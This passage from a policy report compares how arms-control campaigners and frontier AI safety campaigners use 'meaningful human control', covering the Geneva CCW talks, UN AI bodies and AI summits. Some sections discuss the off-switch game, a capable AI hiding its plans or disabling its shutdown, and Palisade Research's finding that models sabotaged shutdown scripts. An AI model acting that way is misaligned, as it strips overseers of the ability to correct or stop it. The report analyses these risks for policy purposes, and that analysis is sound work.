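*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) ("Human control in the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems"), by researchers who advise Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, uses similar criteria. It looks for an operator who understands the system, predictable behaviour, monitoring, an effective way to intervene, and a person who bears responsibility. It treats swarms and weapons that have lost their data link as special cases. A lost link is especially awkward because armies want autonomy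 partly so that a drone can keep going when the enemy jams its signal. Nobody can then call the drone back, so any control has to come from decisions people made before launch.

### Rival wordings

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, focuses on whether users can foresee a weapon's effects. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users probably won't know who or what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where. The ICRC would therefore prohibit weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict.

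Besides predictability, the Red Cross wants limits on what autonomous weapons can target. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on those that a person's presence can trigger. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. Under the proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carried troops in the morning, by contrast, may be full of civilians by the time a drone finds it.

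Stop Killer Robots wants the same ban on weapons that target people. In an August paper, Stop Killer Robots (2026) also objected that the talks were focusing increasingly on legal compliance, when human control over force matters for broader reasons. So for the coalition, a lawful attack can still be unacceptable if a machine chose the person to target.

The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase from a 2012 Pentagon directive. American officials have argued that "control" suggests manual operation, and that a weapon may sometimes carry out a commander's intentions more accurately without it. The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, so the phrase sets no minimum. Elsewhere, the directive's 2023 revision is more specific. It requires designers to keep each engagement within the time and area that the commander intended,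 and to make the weapon stop or ask for instructions if it can't. Those are two of the limits campaigners want. Britain's wording, which UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* quotes as "context-appropriate human involvement", is looser, at least as written, because a person could be involved without controlling anything.

The wording in Geneva weakened as the talks went on. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the 2024 draft would have prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. Article 36 (2025) liked that an early 2025 version paired a duty to keep control with a prohibition. The December draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), still had "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On 1 September 2026 Human Rights Watch urged delegates to link the word "human" to both "judgment"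 and "control". The report that governments adopted three days later refers to "control and human judgment", which could be read as allowing software to do some of the controlling.

The Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 overstated the change in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) ("AI weapons with a lower threshold for 'human control': a disaster?") when it reported that language on human control had dropped out of the text. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, the chair describes a requirement of control and human judgment, with details of how people are to exercise it. He said the purpose was compliance with the law of armed conflict, which is narrower than the coalition's purpose. Russia told the same meeting that each state should choose its own forms of control. According to another United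 Nations transcript, Turkey had already stated that the words created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regrets that the report doesn't fully reflect the progress of the talks, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven thought the debate lacked a theory of control. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) adapts one from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that for a person to be morally responsible for an action, it must come from a process that responds to reasons and that the person accepts as their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to people, software and machinery working together, and set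 two conditions for meaningful human control.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. If they have a good reason for it not to act, it doesn't act. A lift door that reopens when it touches a hand meets this condition in a small way, although nobody is operating it. A system with a human in the loop may still fail the condition, for example if a soldier presses "fire" without any idea of what the target is.

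*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the engineers know how a weapon behaves but never expected anyone to use it in a city, while the officer who uses it there accepts responsibility but doesn't know how it works. The condition is not met, because no one person has both kinds of understanding. The Stop Killer Robots coalition also connects control with responsibility, telling delegates in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

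The theory explains well why a person's presence isn't enough for control, but it doesn't fully satisfy either campaign. A weapon that reliably recognised civilians and surrendering soldiers might meet both of the theory's conditions while selecting human targets itself, and the coalition would still want it banned. A superintelligence that always did what people had good reason to want would meet the tracking condition even if nobody could switch it off. Most frontier campaigners would consider that reckless, since people couldn't correct the system if it stopped responding to their reasons. It is also unclear whose reasons count. A commander who wants a massacre has reasons for it, and the theory excludes them only if someone else can decide which reasons are moral.

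### Control over something more capable

For the frontier campaign, human control means that people can understand what an AI system is doing, correct it and shut it down, even if it is more capable than they are. An officer may not understand a drone, but the drone won't try to mislead the officer. A capable general system with a goal, however, could work out that being switched off would stop it from achieving that goal. It would then have a reason to hide its plans or disable the switch, even if it had no fear of death.

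*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others, analyses a simple version of this problem. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. The action is worth *U* to the person, who knows its value, while the robot has to guess. Acting at once is worth E[*U*] on average, and switching off is worth zero. If the robot waits, the person allows the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth

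E[max(*U*, 0)],

which is never less than either alternative. If *U* is equally likely to be +10 or −8, acting at once is worth 1 on average and waiting is worth 5. A robot that wants what is best for the person should therefore leave the switch alone.

The result depends on the robot being uncertain about *U*. If it is certain that *U* is +10, it gains nothing by waiting, and if it expects the person to make mistakes, it may do better to ignore the person. So control in this sense depends on the system's goal and its certainty, as well as on the switch. The weapons talks have no real equivalent, because they deal with what a commander may do with a machine that has no preferences about the outcome.

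A working off switch isn't enough either. OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026, but took more than a week to realise that it needed to.

### One phrase in two red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which CeSIA helped to organise, uses "meaningful human control" in both senses, and its examples show how much they differ. One would prohibit weapons that kill people "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". Another, which it calls the termination principle, would prohibit developing AI systems unless people can shut them down at once "if meaningful human control over them is lost". The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line, so these are illustrations rather than draft law.

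In the weapons example, human control applies to an act of killing. An army that used a weapon without human control would cross the line even if it could switch the weapon off. The termination principle applies to a whole system, even one that has never hurt anyone. People could temporarily lose control of the system without anyone crossing the line, as long as they could still shut it down.

If weapons only had to meet the termination principle, an army could use any killer drone with a reliable off switch. Applying the 2013 standard for attacks to AI agents would require a person to understand and start each important action, which would leave little point in having an agent.

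The two campaigns also treat shutdown differently. The Geneva draft made the ability to deactivate a weapon one part of control, while the termination principle requires that people still be able to shut a system down after they have lost control of it. The principle comes from the Universal Guidelines for AI (2018), which referred only to "human control". The Red Lines text adds the word "meaningful" but none of Article 36's conditions.

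### Three cases

A drone, an overworked officer and a disobedient software agent give different results under these tests. Some of the verdicts are open to argument.

| Test | Drone in a bounded area for 30 minutes | Officer approving 80 AI-proposed targets an hour | Unarmed agent that resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms campaign | May pass against vehicles, fails against people | Fails | Doesn't apply |
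| Red Cross | Passes only if predictable and aimed at military objects | Its proposed weapon bans don't directly apply | Doesn't apply |
| American phrase | Probably passes | Doubtful | Doesn't apply |
| Geneva report | Probably passes if the attack is lawful | Probably outside the definition | Doesn't apply |
| Tracking | Depends on the surroundings | Probably fails | Fails |
| Tracing | Passes if the commander understands the drone | Doubtful | Depends on the developers |
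| Frontier control | Passes | Can shut it down, may not understand it | Fails |

A commander sends a drone to attack armoured vehicles in 4 square kilometres of farmland, and it disarms itself after 30 minutes. With the traffic assumed above, there is a one-in-three chance that a civilian vehicle will enter the area in that time. That risk may be acceptable if the software can tell a tractor from a tank. It is much less acceptable near a town, where more of the relevant moral reasons depend on things the drone can't recognise. The drone might still not meet a strict reading of Article 36's 2013 conditions, because nobody learns before it strikes why it picked a particular vehicle. The coalition now wants to regulate such a weapon rather than prohibit it, provided people keep meaningful control. If the drone targeted soldiers instead, the coalition and the Red Cross would ban it however small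 the area.

Whether the Geneva report covers the drone may depend on how the order specifies the target. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, gives the report's definition as weapons and technology that together can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair explained on the last day that this includes weapons that choose from a category of targets. A specific group that the attackers have identified themselves is different. So a drone ordered to hit any tank in the area would count as autonomous, but one ordered to hit a particular tank formation apparently might not.

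For the frontier campaign, this is an easy case. The drone has no way to outwit its operator, and its battery will run out.

An officer who reviews 80 proposed targets an hour has 45 seconds for each, and no time to consult a colleague or look at another image. If a tenth of the proposals are wrong, an officer who catches half of the errors still approves four bad targets an hour. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had often spent even less time, about 20 seconds, on each target from a system they knew to be wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli army disputed the magazine's account of how the system worked.

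The arms campaign group Article 36 (2015) told British MPs that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Enemark similarly told a parliamentary committee that giving AI more of a weapon system's functions may reduce human control unacceptably, even if people keep some of them. The American phrase may also exclude button-pressing of this kind, since the United States said in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that an operator who reflexively approves recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any.

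The new Geneva definition probably doesn't cover it, because a person intervenes each time. The definition might apply if the same software could also fire without the officer, since it depends on what a system is capable of. EJIL: Talk! warns that, read literally, this could cover even separate sensors and analytical tools that feed a targeting network.

Responsibility is also hard to assign. The officer accepts each target but can't know why the software proposed it, so it may make more sense to trace responsibility to the commander who set the pace.

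Frontier AI safety campaigners would first notice that someone can turn the software off. But they would also recognise the officer's problem, because people who supervise AI agents often have more output than they can read. If a general model had acquired an unintended aim in training that affected its proposals, the officer could rarely detect it in 45 seconds.

Suppose a company tells a software agent to stop, and the agent rewrites the shutdown script and carries on. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), from Palisade Research, reports that in tests several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even after explicit instructions not to. The agent has no weapon and no target, so neither the coalition's treaty nor the Geneva report would cover it. It clearly fails the tracking condition, because it does not respond to a plain human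 reason, the instruction to stop. It might still pass the tracing condition if an engineer knew the risk and accepted responsibility for running it, in which case someone would be to blame even though nobody was in control.

### Whether the shared phrase carries a shared demand

Meeting one campaign's demand for human control would not necessarily meet the other's. A government could agree to the arms campaign's whole treaty and still let companies build agents that nobody can switch off. It could also meet the frontier campaign's standard with weapons that hunt people, as long as the weapons obeyed commands. A joint appeal that asked only for "meaningful human control" would have the vagueness that Stix and Maas warned about. Governments can take advantage of vague wording. Turkey, for example, was ready to accept the September text because it read the references to control as changing nothing.

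The officer's case suggests a narrower demand that both campaigns could support. When AI proposes targets, no army should count a person's approval as a safeguard unless that person has enough time and information to judge the proposal, and the authority to refuse it. Arms campaigners would want this rule to protect the people on the target list. Frontier campaigners would want it because someone approving targets in a hurry won't detect a model with aims of its own. Targeting software is already on Stop Killer Robots' agenda. The rule would follow UNIDIR's old advice to specify what people are supposed to control, and a joint text could omit the word "meaningful".

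## Which governments engage, and in which forums

Any rule that both campaigns wanted would still need a forum able to adopt it. Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the CCW. They discuss frontier AI at a series of summits and in new UN bodies whose mandates exclude military matters. Most of the governments pushing hardest for a weapons treaty have no frontier AI companies, while several that have done most for frontier AI safety resist such a treaty.

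### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The CCW dates from 1980 and is a framework convention. The main treaty has few rules about particular weapons, so states add protocols to it. There are five so far, and the most recent, from 2003, deals with unexploded munitions left behind after a war.

Experts began meeting informally about autonomous weapons in 2014, and a formal expert group took over in 2017. In 2019 governments agreed on guiding principles. Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute recalls two of them in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. In 2023 governments asked the group to work out the elements of a possible instrument by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group finished in September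 2026 with the report whose weakened wording on human control disappointed Human Rights Watch.

The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Military powers are willing to negotiate there partly because they cannot be outvoted.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, where every UN member can vote on disarmament, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted in favour, nine abstained and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Magnus Løvold covers the talks for a newsletter from Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules.

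The vote put pressure on the CCW but could not compel it to do anything. It also wasn't quite a vote for a treaty, because "an instrument" can be non-binding. Several other counts were in circulation that autumn, and they measure different things:

| Number of states | What they supported | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | Negotiations on "an instrument" | General Assembly vote, 29 October |
| 130 | A legally binding instrument | Stop Killer Robots |
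| 98 | A legally binding instrument, halfway through the November conference | Stop Killer Robots |
| More than 70 | Starting negotiations | Stop Killer Robots and the Red Cross |
| 50 | A strict negotiating mandate | Ireland's group, 22 October |
| 7 | A draft protocol within a year | The seven proposers |

The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 are CCW parties, that is about three-quarters of the membership. Such a count may group governments that would merely accept a binding protocol with those that demand one, but the Swiss broadcaster swissinfo also reported nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating binding rules. By any of the larger counts, the arms campaign has persuaded most governments, but not those with the most advanced weapons.

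### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November to decide what should follow the September report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had made the most ambitious proposal. Under it, an expert group would have negotiated for 25 days in 2027 and delivered a draft protocol the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

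Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower version on 23 October, with 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end. He wanted a text that the whole conference could accept, so the proposal may not be what Peru would have asked for on its own.

The United States wanted neither. In a paper of 4 November it proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument.

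On the Monday Russia blocked the agenda. Schialer's proposal nevertheless had the backing of a clear majority early in the week, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Then the drafting began. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the successive versions:

- By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark disputed wording, surrounded all the operative parts. "Consider and formulate" was an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" an alternative to "protocol".
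- On Friday afternoon delegates discussed a "framework protocol" that would mainly restate existing law. Hardly anyone knew what the term meant, since the CCW is itself a framework.
- At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty.
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

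The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing any negotiations. The conference's experts have until 2028 to draft an instrument, whose legal force is undecided.

Løvold's conclusion that Russia and the United States got what they had sought is about right for Russia. The United States, however, had asked for five years and an instrument that was certain to be non-binding. It got two years, and whether the instrument would be binding was left open. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, diplomats accused Russia of filibustering but said the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept.

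Officials welcomed the outcome more warmly than campaigners did. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she admitted that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called it a significant step forward in a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners' view is more accurate, because the experts will also have to decide by consensus, and any party that objected to the word "negotiate" in 2026 can block the word "binding" in 2028.

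The alternative is to leave the CCW, as landmine and cluster munition campaigners did. In 2016 the General Assembly voted to open the negotiations that produced the nuclear ban treaty the next year. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, which is how long the cluster munitions talks took. A process outside the CCW could also include countries that have never joined it. On the last day in Geneva, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of these countries.

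### What the main governments want from a weapons agreement

The American paper argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, according to Edwards's (2026) Newsweek article, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. It also argues that governments can agree on non-binding rules faster than binding ones and update them as technology changes. It warns that a treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it, so allies and enemies might operate under different rules. It adds that nobody has established that these weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions may reduce the danger to civilians.

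The argument that autonomy can make weapons safer is worth considering, because a missile that recognises a school bus and turns away is better than one that doesn't. But it supports allowing some autonomous functions, which Stop Killer Robots would also allow. The argument that non-binding texts are faster to agree is weaker, because they also need consensus in the CCW, and seven years passed between the 2019 guiding principles and the 2026 report.

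China was not among the five countries that voted no in October, and in Geneva it was among those expressing support for, or openness to, a new protocol. That support may commit it to little. In a 2018 paper for the talks, China described the weapons it had in mind as lethal, fully autonomous, indiscriminate, impossible to stop once started, and able to teach themselves abilities beyond what people expected. No sensible army would want such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would leave China free to build nearly everything that Stop Killer Robots worries about. The definition is closer to what the frontier campaign fears than to any drone now in use.

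European governments are divided, and reports of their views conflict. France, Germany and Italy joined the Irish-led call of 22 October for a strict mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), another summary of Guardian reporting. The United Kingdom did not. A month later, the same site's summary of the closing session listed France and Germany, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, as resisting a new law and preferring a non-binding agreement. France and Germany may have wanted negotiations but been willing to settle for a weaker result, or they may have changed position in the meantime. Either way, an alliance shouldn't count on them for firm support.

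Blanchard, writing before the conference, thought that presenting the choice as a treaty or nothing hid much of this. Research at the Stockholm institute found that officials were weighing how restrictive the rules should be, whether they should cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm, and whether to seek all of them at once or add them gradually. Some feared that a modest agreement would use up the chance of a strong one. Others thought a declaration could influence armies now and lead to law later. Governments may therefore agree on more than their speeches suggest. The November result was a poor test of whether they do, because one delegation had no authority to negotiate.

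### The frontier AI summits

Intergovernmental talks on frontier AI safety began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models. These promises were voluntary, and no government committed to limiting what companies could build.

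The summits then moved away from safety. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and gave more attention to investment and the public benefits of AI. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused to. India held the AI Impact Summit a year later, with development and access to the technology high on the agenda. Campaigners for a treaty on superintelligence would have found a more promising audience at the first summit than at the fourth.

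The more durable result has been the safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study how they fail. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of Bletchley. In November 2024 ten members formed an international network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States has renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

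The institutes give frontier campaigners officials with the technical skill to examine the systems the campaigners are worried about, which the arms campaign has never had. But the institutes mostly advise, and their network does not make law. They also depend heavily on companies for access to unreleased models.

### The UN panel and the line around military AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and write an annual report on the technology's opportunities and risks. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel elected Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as its co-chairs in March 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to every country, where governments, companies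 and others discuss the report and other topics.

Neither may deal with military AI, either. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, limits both to the "non‑military domain". The restriction is a single clause in the preamble, and the resolution gives no reason for it.

The exclusion of military uses predates these bodies. The General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China, and both were also confined to non-military uses. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, the first binding international agreement on the subject, leaves out national defence. The United States, China and the EU have all drawn this boundary, so it can't be the work of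 one obstructive government.

The resolution doesn't explain why it leaves out military AI, so the reasons have to be inferred. Armed forces don't want foreign experts reporting on their systems, and a government that expected such reports would have had reason to oppose the panel. Leaving out military AI made it easier for the whole membership to agree, and the resolution passed by consensus. It also protected an existing division of labour, since disarmament diplomats already had the CCW and the First Committee, and in Europe defence remains largely a national matter. Many developing countries cared more about getting access to AI than about either kind of danger. The resolution's agenda for the Dialogue reflects this, with items on sharing computing power, building skills and open-source software.

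Some governments soon became dissatisfied with the bargain. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The drawback is clearest with general models. Anthropic's Claude is part of the Pentagon's targeting system, and the same family of models writes code for banks. The panel can study whether such a model deceives the people who supervise it in a bank, but not whether it deceives an officer who has 45 seconds to approve a target, where the mistake might matter more. Delegates in Geneva discuss weapons without a scientific panel of their own. Despite its name, the expert group there consists of government delegations.

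The panel's findings can still inform debates about the use of force, even though the panel can't draw conclusions on that subject itself. For example, if it finds that people trust a model's advice too readily, any delegate in Geneva may quote the finding, and campaigners can say what it implies for the use of force.

The boundary complicates a joint campaign's appeal for limits on both frontier models and weapons. The limits on weapons would fall outside the Global Dialogue's scope. The CCW could consider them, but it has no authority over a company in San Francisco that trains a general-purpose model.

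### Where the tracks meet

In the autumn of 2026, the UN Security Council twice discussed both subjects in the same meeting. In September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke there, and Bengio warned of AI that acts outside human control. In response, the United States rejected international controls on AI and China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

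On 24 November, three days after the Geneva conference failed to agree on negotiations, António Guterres gave the Council a speech that came close to a joint platform for the two campaigns. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify their risks. He also wanted only humans to decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and he repeated his call for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. He urged countries to establish AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

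Guterres's speech shows that the two campaigns' demands are compatible, even if no one claims that autonomous weapons are a form of superintelligence. The speech carried less weight because he leaves office at the end of December. The Security Council is a poor place to make law on either subject, since the United States and Russia can each veto its resolutions.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) seem like a more suitable forum. The Netherlands and South Korea started them in The Hague in 2023. They cover all military AI, including software that proposes targets, so they could address general models used in a headquarters as well as drones. The Hague summit produced a Call to Action and the 2024 summit in Seoul produced a Blueprint for Action, both non-binding. Stop Killer Robots attended the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, and complained that "unenforceable guidelines"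 were not enough (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

Even guidelines have become harder to agree on. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the REAIM text in The Hague. China did not endorse the Seoul blueprint. Reuters reported at the time that only 35 of the 85 governments present in A Coruña signed, and that the United States and China did not. The softer process has therefore not kept the great powers involved, despite its defenders' hopes. An alliance can still use REAIM to meet defence officials, but it is a weak means of getting a commitment from the governments that matter most.

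The same two governments have been more forthcoming about nuclear launch. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, and China and the United States made a similar statement in 2024. Russia has made no comparable promise. Campaigners could press it for one, though its conduct in Geneva gives little reason for optimism.

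### Washington and Beijing

Only the talks between the United States and China bring together the two countries with the leading AI companies. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without saying what they were, while China said both countries would keep AI "always under human control".

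US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

The Shenzhen meeting took place in the same week as the Geneva conference. Bot Mutiny reports that American delegates in Geneva told other governments that the presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but that the delegates still resisted a binding treaty. The United States has long been willing to endorse human involvement as its own policy but objects to an international law that would define what involvement means, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

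Frontier campaigners have reason to welcome the bilateral channel, because an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face could cross borders within minutes, and a government that wrongly blamed a rival might retaliate. Arms campaigners have less to gain, because the word "involved" could describe the officer who approves a target every 45 seconds, and 126 other CCW parties are not part of the talks. But arms campaigners could join a frontier group in asking the two governments to publish what they agreed in Shenzhen. The request would commit neither campaign to the other's treaty, and publication would show whether Bessent's version was right.

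### Whether support for a weapons treaty carries over

No UN body has voted on limiting the development of frontier AI, so there is no equivalent figure to compare with the 163 votes in October. Governments' actions on each track provide a rougher comparison.

| Government | Weapons treaty | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes it | Early leader on safety testing; now rejects international controls |
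| China | Open to a protocol, probably a narrow one | Signed at Bletchley and Paris; wants global governance |
| Russia | Blocked negotiations | Did not sign at Bletchley |
| United Kingdom | Resists binding rules | Hosted the first summit and built a leading institute |
| Japan and South Korea | Resist binding rules | Members of the institutes' network; Seoul hosted a summit |
| France and Germany | Backed a mandate, then reportedly hesitated | Bound by the EU's AI Act; France hosted a summit |
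| Austria, Belgium and Ireland | Lead the push | Bound by the EU's AI Act |
| Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Lead the push | Little direct influence over frontier developers |

Government support for frontier AI safety does not always carry over to autonomous weapons. Britain, Japan and South Korea have all put money and staff into testing frontier models, but would rather not be bound by a weapons treaty. They see no inconsistency in this. Each has a capable army, a close alliance with the United States and at least one dangerous neighbour, which are reasons to resist a treaty but not to want an AI system that no one can control.

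Of the seven countries that proposed the one-year deadline, only Brazil and Ireland signed the Bletchley declaration in their own names. This reflects Britain's choice of guests more than the other countries' views. Their diplomats favour international law on principle and might well support rules on frontier AI. Austria, Belgium and Ireland already have such rules, because the AI Act places safety duties on the developers of the largest models.

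Governments that support a ban on autonomous weapons would probably be less enthusiastic about a halt to frontier AI development. Panama, for example, would lose nothing from a ban on weapons that target people, because it has no plans to build them. A halt to frontier development might deprive it of better medical software or cheaper translation, and would leave the most advanced systems with the countries that had already built them. The agenda of the Global Dialogue suggests that many governments want more AI. They might support safety tests for companies in California but still vote against a halt.

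The votes would also matter less, because limits on frontier AI depend so heavily on the United States and China, where the leading companies are. Other countries would have some leverage, since they could deny those companies a market or refuse to host data centres, but they couldn't stop a laboratory in either country.

### What a joint campaign would do to access

A frontier AI safety group doesn't need an alliance to take part in the arms talks. Anna Hehir leads work on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, and she and Max Tegmark both commented on the November conference to the international press. The institute had also commissioned a poll in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. It did this under its own name while campaigning elsewhere against superintelligence. No government seems to have ignored it in Geneva because of that other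 campaign.

Putting both subjects into one text would be much riskier there because of the consensus rule. Suppose that each of the 128 parties has an independent one per cent chance of objecting to a draft. The chance that nobody objects is

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%.

If adding frontier AI raised each party's chance of objecting to two per cent, the chance of agreement would fall to about 8 per cent. This is only an illustration, because governments don't decide independently and Russia's chance of objecting is far above one per cent. But it shows why negotiators who need everyone's consent try to keep the subject narrow. A broader subject also gives delegations that want to stall more to argue about, such as the definition of superintelligence.

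This danger would shrink outside the CCW, because a majority could go ahead over objections. But that majority would not include the United States, whose participation the frontier campaign needs.

The effect of an alliance would depend on the country. Stop Killer Robots' members could introduce a frontier AI safety group to foreign ministries in Vienna, Dublin or Mexico City that it might otherwise struggle to reach. In London, an alliance looks less favourable to the frontier side because it has allies in the government that created the AI Security Institute, and demanding a weapons treaty would involve a defence ministry that has opposed one for years.

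The two campaigns will have an opportunity to work together on the UN panel in 2027, when the General Assembly is due to review the Global Digital Compact, which led to the panel and the Dialogue. Resolution 79/325 allows the Assembly to reconsider the terms of reference of both bodies at the same time. The campaigns could ask for a narrow exception to the panel's military exclusion, so that it could assess how general models perform when officers use them to choose targets. Neither campaign would have to endorse a treaty, a halt or a definition of control. But a government that accepted the panel only because of the military exclusion might respond by trying to close it.

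## Whether joint appeals strengthen or blur the message

Since 2015, people from both campaigns have signed a series of public appeals. Six of the best known collected about 160,000 signatures and a lot of press coverage, but there is no good evidence that any of them changed a law. Only one, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, covered both autonomous weapons and loss of control, and the leading groups campaigning against autonomous weapons did not sign it. The other five kept the two sets of demands separate, so they mostly show what happens when supporters of one campaign sign the other's appeals.

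### From a ban to a plea for protection

The Future of Life Institute released the first letter in July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. It called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) counts 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people among the signatories by January 2016. Researchers made up only about 15 per cent of the total, but the arms campaign had lacked their support. They included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 21 of his staff.

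Several signatories also feared general AI. *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, lists among them two of the centre's founders and three of its advisers: Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell.

The researchers' reasons differed somewhat from the coalition's. They warned of an arms race and of cheap weapons reaching terrorists and dictators. They also worried that AI weapons would "tarnish their field" and turn the public against AI in general. The coalition welcomed the letter, although the word "offensive" excluded some weapons that the coalition then wanted to ban. This was close to the limited cooperation that Stix and Maas later proposed. A week after the letter, Peter Asaro, a philosopher who had co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, cited it in an essay titled *Ban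 Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The title shows that at least one prominent arms campaigner was willing to make the researchers' kind of argument.

The second letter came from the founders of AI and robotics companies in August 2017, after governments cancelled a meeting in Geneva because some hadn't paid their UN dues. The 110 signatories of Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) include Musk, Hassabis, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, and company founders in China and Russia. They called autonomous weapons a Pandora's box, but they didn't mention a ban and asked governments only to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

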